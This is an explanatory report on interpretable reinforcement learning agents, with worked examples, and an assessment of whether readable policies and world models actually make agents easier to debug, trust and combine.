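# Interpretable models in reinforcement learning agents: do they make agents easier to debug, trust and combine?

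## What are the parts of a reinforcement learning agent, and when is one interpretable?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards choices that bring in more reward. Agents trained this way have beaten strong human players at Go, chess and poker. Most of them store what they have learned in neural networks, and a person can't follow how these work by reading their numerical weights. A smaller line of research builds agents around parts that a person can read, such as a decision tree, a list of rules or a short program. Its advocates claim that such agents are easier to debug, to trust and to combine with other components. What those claims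 mean depends on which part of the agent is readable and on how "readable" is defined.

### States, actions, rewards and return

Suppose a cleaning robot moves along a corridor of four squares, with a charger on the fourth. The *state* is the square the robot stands on, and the *actions* are "left" and "right". Every move earns a reward of −1, except the move that reaches the charger, which earns 10 and ends the episode. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In a dry corridor, "right" always moves the robot one square to the right, but on a slippery floor the robot might sometimes stay where it is. Together these make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

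The agent's goal is the largest *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, and usually a later reward counts for less than an early one. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward once for each step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

From square 1 the robot needs three moves, with rewards −1, −1 and 10. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $-1 - 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2$. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) gives the usual reasons for discounting: people and animals prefer to get rewards sooner, money invested early is worth more, distant rewards are less certain, and the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. For example, if no reward exceeds 10, a discount factor of 0.9 caps the return at 100.

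Real agents often lack direct access to the state. A robot with a camera instead receives an *observation*, in this case a grid of pixels. Different states can produce the same observation, since two stretches of corridor may look identical.

### Policy, value function and world model

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. In the corridor, the best policy is always to go right. A *value function* estimates future return, either from a state, written $V(s)$, or from an action taken in that state, written $Q(s,a)$. Under the best policy, the corridor's values are 10 for square 3, 8 for square 2 and 6.2 for square 1. From square 2, going right is worth 8 and going left is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 6.2 = 4.58$. An agent with both values can derive its policy by choosing the action with the larger value.

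Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, finds such numbers from experience. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes its update rule as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the robot still has 0 down for "right" in square 2 but has already learned that square 3 is worth 10. It goes right, pays 1, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the entry rises from 0 to $0.5 \times (-1 + 9) = 4$. Repeated visits bring it to 8. A table of this kind works for four squares and is hopeless for camera images, so deep reinforcement learning replaces it with a neural network that approximates the value function, the policy or both.

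A *world model* is the part of an agent that predicts the next state, and often the reward, that will follow an action. Agents that have one are *model-based*. They can plan, which means trying out sequences of actions in the model before taking any in the world. The agent may learn its model, or the designer may supply it. *Model-free* agents learn a policy or value function directly from experience. The Q-learning robot above is model-free because its table records that "right" in square 2 is worth 8, but not that it leads to square 3.

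In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent has a further layer, a high-level controller that chooses among *skills*, each a learned policy for one sub-task. The chosen skill picks the elementary movements until its ending condition is met.

### Three places for a readable part

Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that asking whether a whole agent is interpretable isn't very useful, because an agent has several components and each may or may not be interpretable. They group the research by whether it concerns the agent's inputs, its models of the environment and the task, or its decision-making.

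Every other part of the agent builds on its input. A robot might receive its corridor as 10,000 pixel values, or as two named quantities, "distance to charger: 2" and "battery: low". Researchers have long written states as objects and the relations between them ("the cup is on the table"). This works where someone can design the symbols by hand, but Glanois and colleagues point out that hand-made descriptions adapt poorly to noisy, real-life settings. The alternative is to extract the objects from raw images. One system they describe locates game objects by sliding a stored picture of each one over the screen, a method called template matching, and feeds the positions to the network that estimates values. A *concept bottleneck* goes further and forces all information to pass through a layer of named, human-understandable quantities. In each case, the names are only as good as the method that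 assigns them. If a neural network labels the battery "low", a person can read the label without knowing how the network arrived at it.

The second place is the policy. It can take the form of a decision tree, a formula, a set of if-then rules or a *programmatic policy*, meaning a short program. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete one for MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. From the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$ the program computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

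- push left: $0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575$
- do nothing: $-0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63$
- push right: $-0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054$

Anyone can work out this policy's choices with a calculator. Near the bottom of the valley, at $x = -0.5$, a car rolling left at $v = -0.02$ gets scores of 0.71 for "push left", −0.98 for "do nothing" and 0.27 for "push right", so it pushes left. If it rolls right at the same speed, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. In both cases the policy pushes the way the car is already moving, as one does on a swing. But at the same spot and at the car's top speed, $v = 0.07$, "do nothing" scores 1.05 and "push right" scores 1.01, so the car coasts.

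The third place for interpretability is the world model. Glanois and colleagues list world models built from decision trees, logical rules and graphs, as well as a physics engine whose parameters the agent fits to its observations. One method they describe cuts video frames into blobs of pixels, tracks the blobs over time, groups those that move alike into objects, and predicts each object's motion with an ensemble of decision trees. Other researchers write the world model as program code. A neural world model whose computation nobody can follow may still be readable in a weaker sense, if a decoder turns its prediction into a picture of the expected next frame. A person can then see what the model predicts, but not how it computes the prediction.

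The reward function could count as a fourth place. Usually the designer writes it rather than the agent learning it, but it may still be hard to check. Some researchers write it as a "reward machine", a small diagram of stages and the conditions for moving between them. Glanois and colleagues consider readable rewards at least as important as readable models of the environment, but found less work on them.

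Few agents are interpretable in every part. Hierarchical agents typically combine a symbolic plan ("fetch key, open door") with neural skills that nobody can read, so a person can follow the order of the sub-tasks but not the movements within them.

### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

A part is *interpretable by design* when a person can read and follow the form in which it runs. The MountainCar program qualifies because the code a person reads is the code that drives the car. A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a trained agent that a separate method produces, such as a heat map of the pixels that most affected a choice. Glanois and colleagues call interpretability a passive quality of a model and explainability an active operation on it, but many writers treat the two words as synonyms.

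*Distillation* trains a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate a trained neural network. If the tree then replaces the network in choosing actions, the agent's policy is interpretable by design. The tree is only a post hoc explanation, and may be wrong about the network, if the network keeps choosing the actions. Surveys do not always separate these two uses. Saulières puts both under "interpretable policy", with a separate group of 54 works in which the agent learns a readable policy directly. Even that group is loose, since 20 of the 54 works are on hierarchical agents and only 12 of those 20 were concerned with interpretability.

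### Simulatability, decomposability and faithfulness

Most of this literature borrows its definitions from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), an essay about ordinary prediction models, not agents. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

*Simulatability* concerns the model as a whole. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Lipton adds that there may be two kinds of simulatability, because the size of a model and the work needed for one answer can grow at different rates. For example, a policy in the form of a full decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions in a row has 1,024 end points, too many to hold in mind, but working out any single action takes only ten checks.

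*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. A tree node that tests "battery below 20%" meets this standard, but one that tests "feature 17 below 0.3" doesn't, however small the tree. A readable policy therefore needs a readable state description. Lipton also warns against taking these parts at face value. In a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

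His third notion, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably converges to a single solution. It matters less here because this report is about the trained agent.

These definitions imply that no type of model is inherently interpretable. Lipton observes that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A model can also be simulatable without being decomposable under Lipton's wording. For example, a three-term formula over unnamed inputs is simple to compute by hand, but nobody can tell what its terms stand for. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), however, treats every simulatable model as decomposable.

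*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches the computation that produced the behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software, contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Lipton describes an example in which one model learned to choose actions in a game, and a second learned to put the first model's internal state into words, using explanations from human players. Training rewarded the second model for producing explanations that resembled the players', so its explanations could be plausible and still misdescribe how the first model chose its actions.

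Researchers often measure something easier, the share of cases in which an explanatory model gives the same output as the original. Bekkemoen finds that this measure is called both "fidelity" and "faithfulness", but agreement on outputs is weaker than faithfulness. Suppose the corridor robot's network steers towards a bright window behind the charger. The explanation "it moves towards the charger" would match its behaviour on every trial as long as the window stayed bright. A policy that is interpretable by design avoids this gap for the step from named inputs to action, but that step doesn't cover how the inputs got their names.

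### No agreed measure

Lipton wrote in 2016 that the term "interpretability" had no agreed meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls it "an ill-defined concept", and Kohler and colleagues find no clear metric for how interpretable a policy is. In *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer define formal measures of how well an agent generalises but decline to define one for interpretability, because they say any such measure may be subjective.

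Simulatability seems the easiest of these notions to test, since researchers can ask people to predict an output and count the errors. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did roughly that with multiple-choice questions about what a formula would return, and reported that no standard protocol existed for such tests. Because studies with people are expensive, many researchers count something else, such as the nodes in a tree. Kohler and colleagues rewrite every policy in the same plain step-by-step code, then measure its size in bytes and the time it takes to compute one action, two proxies that follow Lipton's split. Such proxies measure simplicity, but whether someone can follow a policy also depends on who they are, and an engineer, a passenger and a regulator will need different things from the same agent.

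### World models, mental models and predictable behaviour

An agent's world model is the part of the agent that represents its environment. A person's *mental model* of the agent is their understanding of what it is trying to do, what it notices and when it will fail. People who work with a model-free agent still form mental models of it, even though it has no world model. A readable world model doesn't guarantee that people form correct mental models of the agent, because people may never look at the world model or may misread it.

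"Interpretable" can also describe behaviour that is easy to predict from outside. In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2022) note that explainable planning uses the word for behaviour that matches an observer's expectations, whereas machine learning uses it for mechanisms an expert can inspect. Their experiment concerns the first meaning. They trained several policies to walk through tunnels, each preferring floor cells of one colour, then added a bonus for actions that would help an observer tell which policy was in charge. The observer was a calculation, not a person. As they raised the bonus, their score for how clearly the behaviour revealed the policy rose from 0.30 to 0.51, while the share of tunnels completed without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%. The bonus made the agent's aim easier to infer from its actions, but did not make its inner workings easier to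 read.

A readable policy can also produce behavior that looks odd to someone who hasn't read it. The MountainCar policy fits in three lines, but it makes a car that has to get up one side of a valley drive up the other side first.

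## Why should an interpretable model make an agent easier to debug, trust and combine?

Advocates of readable agents expect that someone who can read part of an agent can find and fix faults in that part, judge when to rely on the agent, and combine the part with others without retraining everything. Readability alone doesn't guarantee any of this, and a small planning problem shows what else is needed.

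### A bridge, a road and one wrong number

A delivery robot has to get across a river. It can take a bridge at a cost of 1, in which case a successful crossing earns 10 and a fall loses 5. Or it can take a road, which costs 5, always gets it across and earns the same 10. If $p$ is the chance that a bridge crossing succeeds, the two routes are worth

$$\text{bridge} = 10p - 5(1-p) - 1 = 15p - 6, \qquad \text{road} = 10 - 5 = 5$$

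In the robot's world model, $p$ is 0.9. That makes the bridge worth 7.5, so the robot takes it. In reality only half of all crossings succeed, so the bridge is worth 1.5 and the road is the better route.

Someone who opens the model finds the entry "bridge success: 0.9" and can compare it with a log of past crossings. If the robot fell in ten of 20 crossings, the entry is almost certainly wrong, because with a true success rate of 0.9 the probability of ten or more falls is about seven in a million. Once the person changes the entry to 0.5, the planner recomputes and the robot takes the road. The correction doesn't have to be exact, since the planner chooses the road whenever $p$ is below 11/15, or about 0.73.

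A model-free robot stores only the values, 7.5 for the bridge and 5 for the road. Its owner may notice that bridge trips bring in 1.5 on average, but the stored 7.5 doesn't show which ingredient is wrong. The gap could come from a success rate of 0.5, a crossing that costs 7 instead of 1, or a fall that loses 65 instead of 5.

This robot may not need its owner's help, though. If it keeps learning with a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the bridge drops below 5 after an average of six crossings, about three of which end in falls, and the robot switches to the road. The readable model has the advantage when falls do serious damage, when the robot has stopped learning, or when the evidence comes from somewhere the robot has never been, such as another robot's log.

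Now suppose the task changes so that success earns 6 and a fall costs nothing. The corrected model gives $0.5 \times 6 - 1 = 2$ for the bridge and $6 - 5 = 1$ for the road, so the robot switches back to the bridge without needing any new test crossings. The model-free robot's stored values describe the old task, so it has to try both routes again.

The example favors readable models because it has only a handful of numbers, each with a name, and exactly one of them is wrong. A learned world model can have many thousands of parameters, most of which don't represent anything people have a word for, and its errors may be spread over several parts.

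### Debugging

The argument that an interpretable model makes an agent easier to debug has three premises: the fault is in one identifiable part of the agent, a person can recognise it there, and changing that part changes the behaviour as intended.

A fault can't be located in a model if the fault is something the model leaves out. Suppose the bridge is safe on dry days ($p = 0.9$) and slippery in the rain ($p = 0.1$), and it rains every other day. Half of all crossings in the log still fail, so the reader still enters 0.5, and the robot takes the road every day for a return of 5. If the model included the weather, the robot would take the bridge on dry days and the road on wet ones, for an average return of 6.25. A person who checks only the entries the model has can easily miss that weather is absent.

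Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in video games. They distil neural agents into short Python programs that receive a list of the objects on the screen. If the list for the submarine game Seaquest leaves out the oxygen gauge, the agent can't learn to act on it. In Ms. Pac-Man, an object detector may treat the maze walls as background, although the agent needs to know where they are to get through the maze.

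Faults can also spread from one part of an agent to another. *DREAMer-VXS* (Chakraborty, 2025) describes an agent that steers a ground vehicle using laser distance readings and trains its policy almost entirely on drives simulated by its world model. If the model misjudges narrow gaps, the policy learns to drive badly through them, and correcting the model does not change the policy until it is retrained. The bridge robot does not have this problem because its planner computes each choice from the current model.

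Whether a person can recognise a fault in a model depends partly on the model's size. Under the heading "Transparency is not enough", Kohler and Delfosse object that some earlier methods return policies with too many decision rules for anyone to follow. It also depends on whether the model's parts mean anything to that person. Chakraborty's world model sums up each moment in 288 numbers, and he reports that they don't separate cleanly into independent factors.

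It can be hard to tell whether even a short program with named inputs is right. Kohler and colleagues distilled an expert's rule for fertilising maize into a program of five tests that reproduced the expert's actions exactly. The first test subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen and checks whether the result is below −17.5. An agronomist can calculate that but would struggle to say whether −17.5 is a sensible threshold. In Atari games, the same kind of subtraction usually gives the distance between two objects, which is much easier to judge.

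The reader also needs evidence from outside the model. The entry 0.9 looks reasonable, but the reader has to check it against a log to find out whether it is correct, and a short log may not be enough. Even if 0.9 were correct, four crossings would include two or more falls about one time in 20.

In one encouraging case from Kohler and colleagues, editing an agent's program worked as intended. Seaquest gives points for destroying enemies but not for each diver the submarine picks up, so the trained agents seldom brought divers to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top of a program to make the submarine go up once it has a diver aboard. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, a similar edit replaced the opponent's position with the ball's.

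The Seaquest edit is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. The fault was in the game's reward, which the edit didn't change, and the new line overrides the old program instead of correcting a step in it. The researchers also knew about the faulty reward from earlier work, so they didn't discover it by reading the program.

For neural world models, it is less clear that an internal change will have the intended effect. According to *RolloutFaith* (2026), existing evaluations test what a model's internal state encodes or how its outputs respond to changes from outside, but they don't alter an internal representation once and measure how later predictions change. An engineer could therefore find the numbers that represent the bridge, change them and see the next prediction improve, without knowing whether the correction lasts to the end of the plan.

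*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could improve an agent by editing its program. Its system, LEAPS, writes programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and handles markers. Three people who could program but had never seen this language were given three mediocre LEAPS programs and half an hour for each. They could change up to five statements, then tried again with a limit of three. With up to five changes, the average score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.25 to 0.92 on a task involving the four corners of the grid, from 0.47 to 0.89 on collecting markers, and from 0.86 to 1.00 on adding them.

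These are large improvements, but it isn't obvious that they came from finding faults. The original program for the four corners consists almost entirely of right turns. The edited version in the paper keeps the right turns and then adds a pair of loops that walks the robot from corner to corner and places a marker at each, so whoever edited it had solved the task by hand. Participants also saw the score of every version they tried, so they could have improved their scores a lot by trial and error.

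Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of manual repair "a property which DRL [deep reinforcement learning] methods lack". But they didn't test whether people could improve a neural policy in the same half hour, for instance by changing its reward and retraining it.

### Trust

The argument about trust is that a person who can see an agent's reasons can judge when to rely on it. This requires that the reasons shown are the ones that produce the behaviour. The person must also be able to tell good reasons from bad ones, including in situations that nobody has tried yet. Finally, the person has to act on that judgement by relying on the agent more where it is reliable and less where it isn't, which is called *calibrated trust*.

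A post hoc explanation can give reasons that played no part in the agent's choice. *Interpretable by Design* (2025) argues that such methods "try to extract information from architectures not designed for extraction", and proposes building separate neural modules into the agent, each for one kind of query. These modules may make the agent's knowledge easier to access. But a person who queries one sees only its answer, not how it was computed, so the answer could still differ from what drives the agent's actions.

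An explanation can also be faithful to how an agent chose but rest on a false prediction. Someone who reads "bridge success: 0.9" and has no log to check it against would think the bridge a sensible choice, because it seems to take little effort and nearly always work. The number does drive the robot's choice, but it is wrong, so reading it would probably raise this person's trust in a robot that is about to fall into the river. To judge when to rely on the robot, people need to know something about bridges as well as about the robot.

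People may also rely on an agent in ways that don't match their judgement of it. Some might trust an agent more simply because it comes with a program they could read, whether or not they read it. Others might reject a good agent because its rules look crude. Trivedi and colleagues write that their programs "can naturally be better trusted since one can simply read and interpret them". They are predicting more trust, which would be a bad outcome if the program were bad. The more modest view, that interpretability only lets people decide whether to trust an agent, avoids this problem.

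Some studies that say they measure trust calibration measure only how much people trust an agent. *ReShap* (2026) includes a "trust calibration task" in which participants watch paired clips of a game, played by the original policy or an interpretable one, and rate on a five-point scale how much they trust each agent's decisions. These ratings could show whether trust is calibrated if researchers compared them with how often each agent was right, ideally situation by situation. For example, an average rating of 4 is too high for an agent that fails half the time and may be too low for one that never fails.

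Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate their trust in Pong policies from four methods, defining trust as the ability to check whether the agent selects the correct action for the correct reasons. The researchers' own programs scored highest. But the practitioners rated this ability without being tested on it, so the scores don't show whether they would have caught a policy that chose correct actions for the wrong reasons.

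Readable structure might also let users trust an agent without reading its model themselves. Trivedi and colleagues point out that programs suit formal verification, in which software proves that a policy has some property, such as never entering a forbidden state. Users can rely on the proof only for the stated property, and only where its assumptions about the environment hold.

### Composition

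The argument for combining parts is that people can join parts with stated meanings without retraining them. This works only if each stated meaning covers everything the other parts depend on and stays true in the new setting. The parts also have to work together, which they may not do even if each is sound. For example, a robot can't follow a skill for crossing the bridge with a skill for climbing the far bank if the first leaves it somewhere the second can't start.

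World models often come up in this argument because they keep facts about the environment separate from any one goal. According to a survey, *World Models* (2026), a learned model "can in principle be paired with new rewards, goals, or planners" without losing what it has learned about the environment. The bridge robot reused its model in this way when its rewards changed.

But nobody had to read the model. The planner would have made the same choice with an opaque network that returned 0.5 for the bridge. The robot could adapt because its model stored the chance of success separately from the rewards. LEAPS is a larger example. It first trains a neural network on 35,000 randomly generated programs, so that programs with similar behaviour get similar codes of 256 numbers each. For each new task, it then searches these codes for a program that earns a high reward. It reuses the network across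 tasks without retraining, even though people can't read the network.

Readability helps an engineer decide whether a part belongs in a new arrangement. If the entry reads "bridge success, unloaded robot: 0.5", an engineer who wants to send a loaded robot knows that the number may not apply. With an unlabelled network, the engineer would have to find out by trying.

Readable policies don't always transfer to larger problems, but reading them can reveal when they will fail. Trivedi and colleagues took policies from grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 squares and ran them on grids of 100 by 100. LEAPS programs for climbing stairs and for finding a way through a maze kept their perfect scores. Decision trees are readable too, but their score in the maze fell from 0.69 to 0.10. A LEAPS program for collecting markers from every square fell from 0.45 to zero. The paper prints an example of this program,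 which is a list of moves without a loop. Anyone who read it could have predicted that it would run out of moves on a bigger grid, and avoided relying on it there.

Kohler and colleagues directly combined two readable programs to play the Atari game Tennis, because no single program of up to 64 nodes matched the neural agent it imitated. They extracted one 32-node program for each side of the net and added a rule that picks between them by comparing the two players' vertical positions. With no further training, the pair did better than a single program of either 32 or 64 nodes. However, the researchers had divided the game in advance so that the halves would fit together. Joining programs made for unrelated tasks would be harder and more useful.

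### Benefits that nobody tested

Papers on readable agents often present these benefits as automatic results of the design. In a section called "Interpretability and Debugging", Chakraborty writes that developers can inspect a world model's predictions, collect data to fix specific weaknesses, and step in when a prediction looks unrealistic. When the agent fails, he writes, they can identify "whether the issue stems from an inaccurate world model or a suboptimal policy".

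None of the paper's experiments tests this claim. They measure reward, exploration, collisions, resistance to sensor noise and the average error of the model's predictions. In an unfamiliar maze, 16% of runs ended in a collision, but the paper comes closest to diagnosing a failure when it notes that the vehicle was sometimes overconfident in narrow passages where the model was uncertain. Chakraborty also writes that his approach "sacrifices interpretability" compared with classical navigation software, which has separate modules for mapping and planning. This doesn't contradict the debugging section, which compares his agent with model-free ones, but he supports both statements only with arguments, not experiments.

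Researchers could test the claim with fairly little effort. They could deliberately damage either the world model or the policy, show people the resulting crashes with and without the world model's predictions, and count how often those people correctly identify the damaged part.

*Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) makes a similar leap in its impact statement. The proposed agent stores what it has learned as a graph of readable states, which "allows for its verification, validation, and adjustment". Linking the graph to system logs would make it "fully auditable". The experiment cited in the same statement tests whether the agent can play the Atari game Breakout competitively and in real time on cheap hardware, not whether the graph makes the agent easier to verify or audit.

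Tests may be lacking partly because researchers haven't agreed on a definition of interpretability. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a workshop paper, counts this disagreement as part of the field's biggest challenge. Researchers can still test whether people can debug an agent, even without an agreed definition. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) evaluates a tool that lets people query an agent's behaviour in a simulated motorway. One of its two user studies gave participants a debugging task and compared the tool with fixed summaries of the same agent's behaviour. The tool is post hoc, but the same study design would work for a decision tree or a world model.

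## How is an interpretable policy built, and what does it cost in performance?

Most reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by making many small changes to its numbers, each in the direction that raises reward. This works for neural networks, because a slightly different weight produces slightly different behaviour, but not for ordinary decision trees. If a robot's tree tests whether the battery is below 20%, moving the threshold to 20.1% usually changes nothing, and in the rare state where it does, the robot switches abruptly to a different action. Most researchers therefore train a neural network on the task first and then copy it into a tree. Others train the tree itself with special techniques, or search among complete programs.

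### Copying a neural expert

The simplest way to copy a trained network, known as the expert, is *behaviour cloning*. The expert performs the task while a log records each state and the action the expert chose. A standard algorithm such as CART then grows a tree from the log, picking at each node the test that best separates the recorded actions. But the log covers only the states that the expert visits. If the expert always drives along the middle of a bridge, a tree that copies it almost perfectly may still drift towards the edge, where the log has no examples.

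DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", fills this gap by letting the tree drive:

1. The expert performs the task, and CART fits a first tree to its choices.
2. The tree performs the task and gets into states that the expert would have avoided.
3. For each of those states, the expert supplies the action it would have taken.
4. CART fits a new tree to all the examples so far, and the process returns to step 2.

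Kohler and colleagues (2025) found that DAgger produced better policies than behaviour cloning on both simple control problems and simulated robots.

DAgger counts every mistake equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive:

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

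Here $V^*(s)$ is the return the expert can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return if it takes action $a$ first. The weight is therefore the expected return the expert would lose by taking the worst action in $s$.

Suppose a robot can go left or right in two states, a fork in a park and the edge of a river. At the fork, left is worth 9 and right is worth 8, so the weight is 1. At the river, right is worth 9 and left, which leads into the water, is worth −11, so the weight is 20. The log contains 90 visits to the fork and 10 to the river, and the tree is so small that it must choose the same action in both states. "Always left" makes 10 mistakes and "always right" makes 90, so DAgger picks "always left" and the robot ends up in the water. VIPER resamples the log in proportion to the weights, which raises the river's share of the examples from 10% to 69% (200 of every 290), so CART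 picks "always right".

Many neural policies don't come with a value function. For these, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action, which in effect treats mistakes as more harmful when the network is confident in its choice.

In the Atari game Pong, where a perfect score is 21, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play perfectly and DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20, they needed 127 and 3,459 nodes. Bastani and colleagues also prove a better worst-case guarantee for VIPER's weighting, but the proof doesn't cover trees grown by CART, so the evidence for VIPER comes from experiments like this one.

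Later results on this advantage are mixed. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted trees of the same size played Pong about equally well. They suggest that the expert's values may have been poorly estimated, or that their trees differed too much from VIPER's because they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth and allowed richer tests. Their 2025 study found that the weighted version performed best across four Atari games, but it ran each method only five times.

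The richer tests matter more. To play Pong, a policy has to compare the height of the ball with the height of the paddle. A tree that can only test one feature against a fixed number, such as whether the ball is above 40, needs many tests to approximate that comparison. INTERPRETER, the 2024 method, gives CART the difference between any two features as an extra feature, so a single node can make the comparison. Trees of this kind are called *oblique*. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features. Seaquest has 172 features and so 14,706 pairs, and the researchers' computer ran out of memory. INTERPRETER therefore drops features that never change, such as the horizontal position of a Pong paddle, which leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs in Seaquest. It then fits ten trees in succession, keeps the best and prints it as a Python program.

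With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat their neural experts on six of eight Atari games. Sixteen nodes were enough for Pong, Asterix and Space Invaders. On simulated robots, INTERPRETER matched the expert on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and on Swimmer, but it couldn't control the walking robot Walker2d or the one-legged Hopper. In the same tests, no tree that tested only one feature per node came close to the experts on Atari, although VIPER had already played Pong perfectly using such a tree with about twelve times as many nodes.

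### Training the tree itself

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if a tree is trained to copy an expert it can't approximate well, the resulting policy performs badly. The expert is trained without regard for what a small tree can express, so it may learn a strategy that needs thousands of nodes when a slightly different one would fit into ten.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the expert by making the tree smooth. Each node computes

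$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\beta\cdot x-\phi)}}$$

where $\beta\cdot x$ is a weighted sum of the features, $\phi$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the node responds. Instead of choosing one branch, the node gives a share $\mu$ to the "true" branch and the rest to the "false" branch, and the policy blends the leaves accordingly. A small change to any number now changes the behaviour slightly, so ordinary training methods work.

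Such a tree isn't easy to read, because every node mixes all the features and every leaf contributes to every decision. After training, Silva and colleagues convert it into an ordinary tree by keeping only the feature with the largest weight at each node and only the preferred action at each leaf. Suppose a node gives position a weight of 0.6 and speed a weight of 0.5, with a threshold of 0.1 and $\alpha = 10$. At position 0.3 and speed −0.4, the weighted sum is −0.02, so the node gives the "true" branch a 23% share of the decision. The converted node ignores speed and checks whether position exceeds 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Position is 0.3, so the robot follows only the "true" branch.

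The loss in performance varied a lot between tasks. On cart pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the average reward barely changed, from 500 to 499.5. On Lunar Lander, where a craft has to touch down gently, it fell from 97.9 to −88, while a neural network scored 87.7. In a simulated task of tracking wildfires with drones, the converted tree scored −36.4, better than the network's −86.7. The converted trees also did far better than trees fitted to a log of the best agent's choices, which scored only 66.3 on cart pole. But that comparison used one-off copying without DAgger's corrections, so it is weak evidence about VIPER.

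*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) removes the conversion step. Its method, SYMPOL, always chooses actions with a hard tree that tests one feature per node. It treats the yes-or-no steps as smooth only when calculating how to improve the tree, so a person reads exactly the tree that training optimised. The value function that guides training is still a neural network, but the finished agent doesn't need it to act. One difficulty is that changing the first test can reroute every state below it, so SYMPOL gathers more experience before each update as training goes on.

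SYMPOL's trees average about 50 nodes, and Marton and colleagues report rewards close to those of neural policies in most of their test tasks. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) restates these results and adds that trees suit tasks whose states consist of categories, where a single yes-or-no question is often natural, but have more difficulty with measured quantities.

### Searching among programs and rules

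Programs can contain loops, so a few lines can handle a task of any length. But the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length. If each of 20 lines could hold any of ten instructions, there would be $10^{20}$ programs to try.

LEAPS, the system of Trivedi and colleagues, avoids this by searching over numerical codes that its neural network turns into programs, instead of searching over program text. It runs the programs from a batch of codes, keeps the codes whose programs earned the most reward, and draws the next batch close to those. Neighbouring codes give programs that behave similarly, so a small step from a mediocre program can lead to a better one. The search needs no expert to copy, but it can only find programs that the network can produce.

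In *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the value function readable instead of the policy. They estimate each action's value as a sum of if-then rules. For the corridor robot, the rules for "right" might be: start with 6.2, add 1.8 if the charger is within two squares, and add 2 more if it is in the next square. That gives the corridor's values of 6.2, 8 and 10. As the agent learns, the method replaces the rule with the smallest weight with a better one. Yang and colleagues report that these agents match or exceed standard neural agents on seven classic tasks. But to follow a decision, a reader has to add up the rules for every action and compare the totals.

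### How much reward does simplicity cost?

The 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues compared the widest range of policies. They took neural experts from a public collection and distilled them into 15 forms: linear policies, ordinary trees and oblique trees of 4 to 128 nodes, and very small neural networks. The 16 tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. Repeated runs produced roughly 40,000 policies.

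No human judged any of the policies. Computing time served as a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and size in bytes for the effort of reading the whole policy. Both measurements depend heavily on how the code is written. In the 2024 study, 64-node trees took 236 microseconds per action in a standard software library and 79 when rewritten as plain Python. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy, rewriting it in the same plain code, before measuring it. Without this step, policies of the same form got nearly the same scores regardless of how many parameters they had.

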